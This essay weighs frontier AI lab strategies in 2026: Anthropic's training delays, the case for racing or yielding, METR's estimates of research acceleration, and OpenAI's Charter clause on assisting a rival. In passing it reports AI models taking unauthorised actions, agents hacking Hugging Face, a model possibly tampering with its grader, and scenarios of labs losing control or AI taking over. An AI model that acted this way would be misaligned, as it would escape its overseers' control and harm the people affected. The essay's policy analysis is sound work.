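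The lead clause may already be half triggered. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its existing models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The clause covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the filing did not identify the future models or give dates for them. The second half of the trigger, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, looks much harder to meet, because OpenAI is automating its own research and Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

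### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had slowed down in three ways. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had held back the general release of some advanced models. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. He presented these steps as voluntary and unilateral.

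The delay to pretraining will last at least six weeks, mainly so that Anthropic can protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improve the model's alignment. No security incident prompted it, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. By contrast, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks earlier in the year, when Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Amodei has said he will extend the pretraining delay if safety work is not far enough along by January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

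Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. It has set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Amodei said the models Anthropic held back had not met the standard the company thinks more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports. That restriction matters because a model can do harm inside the lab before any customer sees it. Amodei called the postponed launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models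 to improve safety*.

The 14-day wait is the smallest of the three steps. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Two weeks might be enough to discover that a model tampers with the program that grades it, but would rarely be enough to find out why and retrain the model.

If Anthropic leads by three months, the six-week delay is about half its lead. The loss may be smaller because lesser research projects are continuing. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that same day, which obliged some funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

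Tech Trenches is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic had also listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its October prospectus. Tech Trenches still believes the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and that seems right. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will give up part of a lead without being forced to, but outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up.

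### Does a leader speed everyone up?

The most obvious objection is that being ahead speeds up the field. Amodei concedes this and calls it "a real tension," but he thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has been worth it overall.

Mowshowitz does not think this is a good trade. On his reading, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and rivals feel pressure to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so persuading other labs to match it would not make up for the added speed. He also uses Amodei's own footnote to argue that a lab does not need to be first if it can lead by example from second place.

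Anthropic's documents give this objection some support. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that the company told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to remaining at the frontier. They also report that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. One week is a small sample, and safety research may need less computing power than training, but the figure makes it hard to believe that most of the frontier work is for safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full prospectus that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

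Amodei replies by listing choices Anthropic made to its own disadvantage, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions very strictly, supporting a Californian safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices disadvantaged Anthropic, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic does not simply maximise revenue, but it does not show that the field is safer, or slower, than it would be if Anthropic were content to be second. For that to be true, the extra influence Anthropic gains by leading would have to outweigh the extra speed its lead brings to the field, and Amodei does not estimate either.

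### Evidence a lab rarely has

Anthropic admits in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies. To invoke the lead clause, it needs to know what its rivals will soon build, including models they have kept secret. The wording makes this worse, because the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" of a lead but ends as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant. A rumour about a rival's new model could be enough to end it.

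Anthropic has found it hard to judge its own position. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration of its progress at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November one METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, thought from reading her colleagues' later findings that Anthropic had crossed it. A commitment to delay may therefore depend on whether a number that nobody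 can measure well is slightly above or below two.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could hand other labs "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable defence for a lab protecting its lead. But another lab that made a promise like Anthropic's would have to act only once it had strong evidence about Anthropic, and the redactions would withhold that evidence. The best answer is to let outside evaluators see what rivals cannot. Anthropic has begun to do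 this through embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside a lab with access like an employee's. However, the second commitment in Appendix A requires evidence from every competitor near the frontier.

### The price of a withdrawn promise

Anthropic had already withdrawn another promise before it withdrew its promise to pause. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model under ASL-3 protections without defining ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. Anthropic answered that it had revised that part of the policy in October 2024 and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But its main list of changes did not mention that it had dropped the commitment. Readers could find the removal only in a marked-up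 copy linked from the same page.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the promises and that breaking them made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another later. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had a dangerous model to release. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but came to a more favourable view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They do worry that other labs, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will take the change as permission to weaken theirs. If that happens, Anthropic's influence over its competitors will have worked against safety.

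The broadest attack came on November 18, 2026, the day before the shares began trading. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the withdrawn pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

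Anthropic could accept much of the charge and still defend its strategy. Its policy commits it to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks other labs are creating. The case for staying in front requires Anthropic to be safer than whoever would otherwise lead and to make the others safer too, but a company could do both and still be unsafe. The statement does more damage to the race to the top, which depends on Anthropic's reputation. Amodei's recruits can put pressure on Google only if they chose Anthropic for its caution, and an engineer who believes the statement will not give caution as a reason for joining.

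## The case for racing to win, and whether the win would last

A lab that races needs to build AGI first and stay ahead long enough for the lead to matter, but it does not need a reputation for caution. The argument for racing is serious, and someone who cares about safety could accept every step.

### Why second place might be permanent

Suppose a lab trains a system that can do all of its researchers' work. The lab runs fifty thousand copies day and night, and within weeks they find a better way to train the next system, which then improves on that method. A rival three months from the same point falls further behind each week. By the end of the year the leader has better hackers, better weapon designs and more money than anyone else, and it can stop the rival from ever catching up, so even an excellent safety team at the rival will have made no difference.

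In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage in this way depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), compared with the usual gap between projects. If the jump takes two weeks and the leader is three months ahead, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it takes twenty years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

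In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing on the grounds that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake in the race with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose this view in *Against racing to AGI*, think he captures its essence. Aschenbrenner also argued that speed could help safety, because a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it for alignment work once AI began to improve itself quickly. On this view, a lab should move fast now so that it has time to be careful when care matters most.

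US officials now talk about winning the AI race. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, and President Trump insisted in September 2026 that the country was leading China "and all others". Neither statement explains what winning would mean. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finishing line, and that nobody talks of a GDP race because GDP doesn't have one. If AI is like GDP, the country in second place loses some income and can try again the next year. The case for racing depends on the lead giving the winner power that the loser cannot undo.

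There are other reasons to want AGI soon, whoever builds it. If AGI can cure diseases, then in every year of delay people die whom it would have saved. More capable AI could also help with safety research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align stronger systems, though it disbanded the team in charge of the plan in 2024. But only the argument from decisive advantage makes it urgent for a particular lab to be first.

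### What becomes of a three-month lead

In this invented example, an "ordinary month" is the progress a lab makes in one month without help from AI. Lab A starts three months ahead of lab B. At month 0, A's AI takes over much of its research. A then moves at twice the ordinary speed for three months, four times for the next three, and eight times for the three after that. B follows the same path three months later. At month 9, A runs short of computers for its experiments and drops back to ordinary speed.

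| Month | A's progress (ordinary months) | B's progress (ordinary months) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| 9 | 45 | 21 | 24 |
| 12 | 48 | 45 | 3 |

For the first nine months B stays exactly three months behind A, so at month 9 it has what A had at month 6. But the gap in what their systems can do doubles every three months, until A is ahead by two years' worth of ordinary progress. The racer only has to assume that research speeds up while A is in front, not that A is cleverer than B or that its three-month lead grows.

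The gap is back to three ordinary months by month 12, because B is still going at full speed when A hits its limit. So A is far ahead only briefly, and it must use that time if its win is to last.

A's lead could also lengthen. Suppose A's better model takes B's customers, and B can't afford the computers to go faster than twice the ordinary speed. At month 9, B has made 15 ordinary months of progress instead of 21, and A's lead has grown from three months to 15.

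Copying narrows the gap, so a lab can't stay ahead of a capable rival for much longer than it can keep its methods and models secret. If B learns each of A's methods one month after A discovers it, and has the computers to use them, B is never more than a month behind. At month 9 the gap is 8 ordinary months of progress instead of 24. If B steals the model itself, the gap in what their systems can do disappears immediately.

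Secrets have been hard to keep. A competitor can train its own model on the answers that a rival's model gives to paying customers, a method called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe a five-level security scale whose top level means keeping out a determined and well-funded state. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a quick effort of a few months was unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5. Anthropic evidently takes the danger of theft seriously, since it delayed its next model partly to protect its weights.

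The racer can answer that automation makes secrets easier to keep. Nobody outside a lab can distil a model that the lab never releases, and a lab whose AI does most of the research has fewer employees for a rival to hire. Both points seem right, but a lab that withholds its best model earns nothing from it and may need the money for computers.

### How much research AI already does

The speeds in the example are invented, but the first doubling may already have happened. The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, because METR's researchers saw data on models that Anthropic had not released. They spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal test scores, computing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR accepts no payment for its work,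 though the labs give it access to their models.

METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Lorica also reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. A doubling is therefore plausible, but METR has not established it.

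A lab that races to win needs the acceleration to continue. METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that its researchers were not confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and was not yet doing much of it alone.

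OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate when working alone rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures look low beside METR's own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured "time horizons" for public models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The study found horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time seems reliable. It changed by less than 10 percent when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*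 (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of more than two in either direction.

Even an error that large would not explain why agents with horizons of a day or more fail at most half-day tasks inside OpenAI. The more likely reason is that a computer can check the answers to METR's time-horizon tasks but not the results of much real research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is growing, so forecasts based on the tests are far too fast. He may be right about the forecasts, but the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so automation does not seem to have stalled.

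AI's judgement is a clearer weakness. METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI is good at carrying out experiments but poor at choosing them, research will speed up only until the people who choose the experiments can't keep up.

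Another METR test measured how much AI agents can add once the easy improvements are gone. Volunteers had spent almost two years competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1 percent faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 percent faster. Human labour had cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent, so at the larger budgets people were better value than the models. This tempers Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, which started from code that nobody had yet made fast. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date.

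In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below half. Neither forecast is independent evidence of a speed-up, since both are responses to METR's assessment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. He is calling for a pause, although he accepts more of the premises behind racing than most people who favor it.

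### Chips, factories and armies

Even if AI research becomes fully automated, a lab needs more than research to dominate anyone. In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguish between AI that improves AI software, AI that also improves chip design, and AI that also expands chip production. A lab can use a better training method the same day, but manufacturing a new chip design takes months and building a new factory takes years. So a rapid explosion would probably begin with software running on existing chips, and it would slow down if better software stopped making up for the shortage of new chips.

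MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody slows AI down. At that rate, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the ordinary rate. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted longer than that, four years, and even it may not have been decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because armies also need large numbers of weapons such as drones. They suggest that a decisive advantage may require a very long lead. For example, an army with AI at level 30 might overwhelm one with AI at level 15, but not one with AI at level 29.

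The racer's best answer is that a lab could gain some kinds of power without building factories. A model that could break into almost any computer network might disable a rival's data centres, copy its research and read its government's messages within a few days, which would fit inside the window in the example. A company that did this would be committing crimes and perhaps starting a war, so it would need either a government on its side or the ability to ignore governments. Most people who want a careful company to win don't want it to be able to ignore governments.

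The lab must also keep control of its system. If AI improves itself so quickly that nobody has time to understand it, the AI may hold the strategic advantage instead of the lab. Faster self-improvement makes being first more valuable, but it also makes the lab less likely to benefit.

### The China argument

Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, is also in San Francisco, but the leaders of both companies often talk about China. They argue, roughly, that an authoritarian government must not get a decisive advantage, that China might get one unless the United States stays ahead, and that the United States stays ahead because its companies compete with one another. On this view, no American company should slow down on its own or accept rules that would slow it.

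Altman, like Amodei, has said that democracies should build AGI first. OpenAI has used this argument to oppose restrictions on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would harm America's chances against China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of the need for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

A country's need to stay ahead is a weak reason for any one of its companies to race. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic is eight months ahead of the best Chinese lab and OpenAI is six months ahead. If Anthropic stops, the American lead falls to six months, but if OpenAI stops instead, the lead stays at eight. A lab can claim to protect its country's lead only by the amount it is ahead of the next American lab, and most labs are not ahead at all.

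A racer could rightly reply that if every American lab reasoned like this, they would all stop and China would win. That is a reason for the labs not to give up the whole national lead together, but it doesn't justify OpenAI cutting its testing from six weeks to three to release a model before Anthropic. Racing among American labs can even shrink their lead over China, since each additional lab with a frontier model is another place to steal one from, and a lab in a hurry is likely to neglect security.

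The argument also assumes that China is racing, or will start racing whatever America does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", with much of the lobbying coming from the technology industry. The industry's interest in the claim doesn't make it false, but the US government hasn't acted as though it fully believes it. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

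Some people who make the China argument also put limits on it. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. In his essay that month, Amodei argued that countries would lose little strategic advantage if they agreed to slow self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". In the example above, a limit of four times the ordinary speed would still leave A three months ahead at month 9, but that lead would equal 12 months of progress at the ordinary speed instead of 24. Whether that loss is small depends on whether A hoped to stay safe or to dominate.

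### Is racing worth it even for the winner?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of the racer's assumptions but still argue that racing is a mistake, even for a selfish actor that is likely to win. They are thinking mainly of states, but their arguments work about as well for companies.

They begin by listing dangers besides an AI takeover: someone using an obedient AGI to seize power, a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that together break society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI because everyone who relies on it outcompetes everyone who doesn't. Solving alignment would by itself remove only the takeover risk. The racer can answer that most of these dangers exist whoever wins, and that competition drives several of them, so a winner powerful enough to end the competition would make the world safer. This is a reasonable answer if the winner is trustworthy,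 but an untrustworthy winner could use its AGI to seize power.

They also argue that society needs time. Parliaments take years to pass laws, rival governments take years to negotiate, and people cannot debate what labs keep secret. The racer's best reply is that societies rarely act on dangers they can't see. The lab heads called for a slowdown in September 2026 after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning. Years of papers about similar risks had achieved much less. More capable AI might therefore lead to better laws sooner. But legislators would still need time to act between the warning and the disaster, and a race shortens that time.

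The strongest objection to racing is that it undermines safety research. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a lab that can't stop without losing the race. Racing also leaves less time to study each model. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability.

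A racer would answer that AI can do safety research too. If AI doubles both the speed of development and the output of safety researchers, they get as much done on each generation of systems as before. But it is doubtful that AI would speed up both equally. Designing evaluations is a central part of safety research, and METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' work on that task. AI may speed up building new systems, where a computer can check the results, much more than it speeds up finding out whether they are safe. People could make up some of the difference by spending more time on safety. At OpenAI, the working time recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026.

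Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in a table of payoffs. On the racer's view, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the dangers, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because the win may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

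This is true only in the strict sense. On their revised numbers, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a lab that took its rival's behaviour as fixed would still race. Their case depends on the claim that a rival is more likely to race if it sees you racing. Suppose racing is certain to provoke the rival, so that a lab that races earns 1. Holding back then pays better if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back too. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but the structure is useful. They take no position on what to do against a rival that will race whatever happens, which is how many people inside the labs see their rivals.

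### If the prize is real, so is the danger

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions used to justify racing also make it dangerous, and that the danger grows with the value of winning. If superintelligence gives its owner decisive military power, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. Haste also makes the winner more likely to lose control of the system. If the winner does keep control, a few people at home gain enough power to threaten their own democracy.

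The racer can reply that nobody will start a nuclear war over a data centre. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives some support for this, noting that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they are probably not racing to build it, and the American lab has less reason to hurry. The racer's argument therefore depends on a rival who believes in superintelligence enough to race for it but not enough to fight over it. Such a rival could exist, since governments often spend money on things they would not go to war for. But that is a narrow range of belief to stake so much on, and visibly explosive progress in one country's AI could convince the other that superintelligence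 is worth fighting over.

A threatened country could also act without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence to dominate others would expect its rivals to stop it, by covert sabotage if possible, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by striking its data centres. If the threat is credible, a lab would keep its lead only until a rival government became frightened enough to end it.

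The best argument for racing despite the threat of sabotage is that sabotage may not work for long. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target, and a leading lab could set thousands of AI agents to finding and fixing its weaknesses. Better algorithms also mean a lab can eventually do without one enormous data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this, and think deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it for good. They also explain why making its computers too secure to hack would be dangerous for the lab. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and a rival that can't see inside may misjudge what the lab is doing and fire them at the wrong building.

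However, the US government might interfere before a foreign one does. Aschenbrenner himself expected it to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he did not think a start-up could handle superintelligence. If he was right, a lab that raced to keep AGI out of the wrong hands would have little say over who ended up controlling it.

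## The case for yielding to a rival

A lab can also give up trying to be first. Yielding makes most sense for a lab that cares how AGI turns out and thinks it will probably lose the race.

Suppose lab B thinks lab A has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AGI if B keeps competing, and an 8 percent chance if B withdraws and A can take its time. B puts its own chance of losing control at 12 percent and its chance of finishing first at one in three. The overall risk is then 14 percent if B competes (two-thirds of 15 plus one-third of 12) and 8 percent if it yields, so B should yield even though it thinks it would be more careful than A in a race. But if a third lab, C, is also close behind, A still has to hurry. A's risk might then fall only to 14 percent, and B would have given up its company without reducing the overall risk.

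### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI is the best-known lab to have promised to yield. In its Charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI "before we do" and would help that project instead. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

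OpenAI explained in the same paragraph that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If OpenAI withdrew, the leader would have one fewer lab to outrun and could spend longer on testing. In formal models of AI races, fewer teams usually means less risk. The leader would also gain OpenAI's researchers, who could work on its safety problems instead of duplicating its products. OpenAI could even call this a success, because under the Charter its mission is fulfilled if its work helps someone else build safe and beneficial AGI.

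But the Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI thus promised to compete as hard as it could until near the end and then help somebody else win. The two promises are consistent, but keeping the first makes the second harder to keep, because by the time the clause applied, OpenAI would have thousands of employees and many investors who had joined in the hope of winning.

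### What is left of the promise

In 2023 OpenAI listed the clause as one of three arrangements meant to keep its incentives sound, along with a cap on investors' returns and a nonprofit that could override the for-profit company. The clause also had some legal force at the time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and other advocates, pointed out that the for-profit's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

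OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its original plan did not mention the Charter, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on including it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new for-profit company to publish the Charter and describes it as setting out the principles the company will use. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the use of those principles among the commitments Delaware secured.

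Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that OpenAI thereby recommitted itself to stop competing and start assisting. It adds that the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not. An attorney general could still argue in court that OpenAI had broken its agreement, but would have to show that a principle the company "will use" obliges it to do something as drastic as assisting a rival.

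In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that does not mention stepping aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. In the statement, OpenAI says it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is closer to slowing down together than to yielding. But OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, and its clause on stepping aside was still on OpenAI's website that summer. OpenAI must keep publishing the clause under its agreement with California, which ends only if both sides consent in writing.

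OpenAI's more recent statements are a better guide to its intentions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, argues that competition between companies "helps prevent a concentration of power". Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI rejects a race with a "sole winner" and hopes that many companies can succeed. These statements are hard to reconcile with the clause, which treats an extra competitor late in AGI development as a danger. OpenAI may have changed its mind for good reasons, but a rival would be unwise to count on its help.

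### Had the trigger been met by March 2026?

In March 2026 critics argued that the clause already applied. Leaders of the frontier labs were forecasting AGI within about two years, and OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, had models about as good as OpenAI's. If Anthropic was a safety-conscious project with a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with it and help it.

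OpenAI's best reply would be that the clause covers a project that comes close "before we do". Whether this means that the rival would finish first or only that it would get close first, the rival has to be ahead, so the clause would not require a lab that is level with Anthropic to help it. OpenAI could add that the two-year trigger was only an example, and that Anthropic had become harder to call safety-conscious because it had just dropped its promise to pause.

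The reply is a sound reading of the text, but it means the clause does not apply in a close race between two labs, which is the kind of race OpenAI said it feared. The clause would apply only when OpenAI was clearly behind and would give up the least by yielding. It has been even easier to avoid since September, because OpenAI's president thinks the company has already reached AGI, in which case no rival can reach it first.

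### Four ways to yield

A lab that assists a rival, as the Charter promises, stays a separate company but sends the rival its researchers, computers and methods. It can attach conditions. For example, lab B might offer rival A half of B's computers if A lets B's safety team test every model before A uses it for research. A has a reason to accept while it needs the computers, but B has little leverage over A after that.

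In a merger, B's owners receive shares in the combined company, so yielding need not ruin them. B's leaders can also ask for seats on the board. A merger is harder to reverse than an offer of help, which makes it more reassuring to A but also more dangerous if B has misjudged A.

B could instead stay in business as a follower, which would stop competing at the frontier and do only safety work. Anthropic objects that safety research needs access to the strongest models, and the Charter makes a similar point. But a follower could get access from the leader. Anthropic let METR, which has no frontier model of its own, study data on unreleased ones. The follower would depend on the leader's goodwill and would need someone to pay for its computers. It could also start racing again, so the leader might not relax much.

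Finally, B could leave the field by closing its laboratory and deleting its models. B wouldn't need to find a trustworthy rival first, and it would add nothing to anyone else's research. But it couldn't stop its former employees from joining A or C, and data-centre owners would rent the computers it had used to somebody else. If most of B's researchers went to the least careful lab, leaving could be worse than helping the most careful one.

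### The merger that almost happened

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then on the board, later testified in the Musk lawsuit that within a day or two the board was considering a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The Information noted that the merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left three years earlier.

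Sutskever testified that he joined a call on which Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, were excited by the proposal but raised practical obstacles. He said he did not know what these were, and that the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Marketing AI Institute guesses that the two companies' complicated agreements with investors were to blame. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Helen Toner most of all, though he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. Toner disputed his account when it became public in 2025.

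The testimony shows that the companies talked, but it is weak evidence for yielding as a safety measure. Nobody had concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The board had lost confidence in its chief executive and needed a new one, and Anthropic would have gained a company much larger than itself.

In a more relevant exchange that weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Anyone who takes the Charter seriously has to agree with her in principle, since a company that exists to make AGI go well might serve that purpose best by closing. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which this was true, but that at the time the answer was "definitely" no. Even if a board votes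 to yield, it cannot make its researchers work for the rival it has chosen. OpenAI's staff settled the matter when nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days.

### One researcher leaves

Employees can also yield on their own, by resigning. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'*. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

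Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Giving them up makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would, because a lab under pressure to race has to cut corners. So his resignation is evidence of how the race looks to an insider, but not of any particular misconduct.

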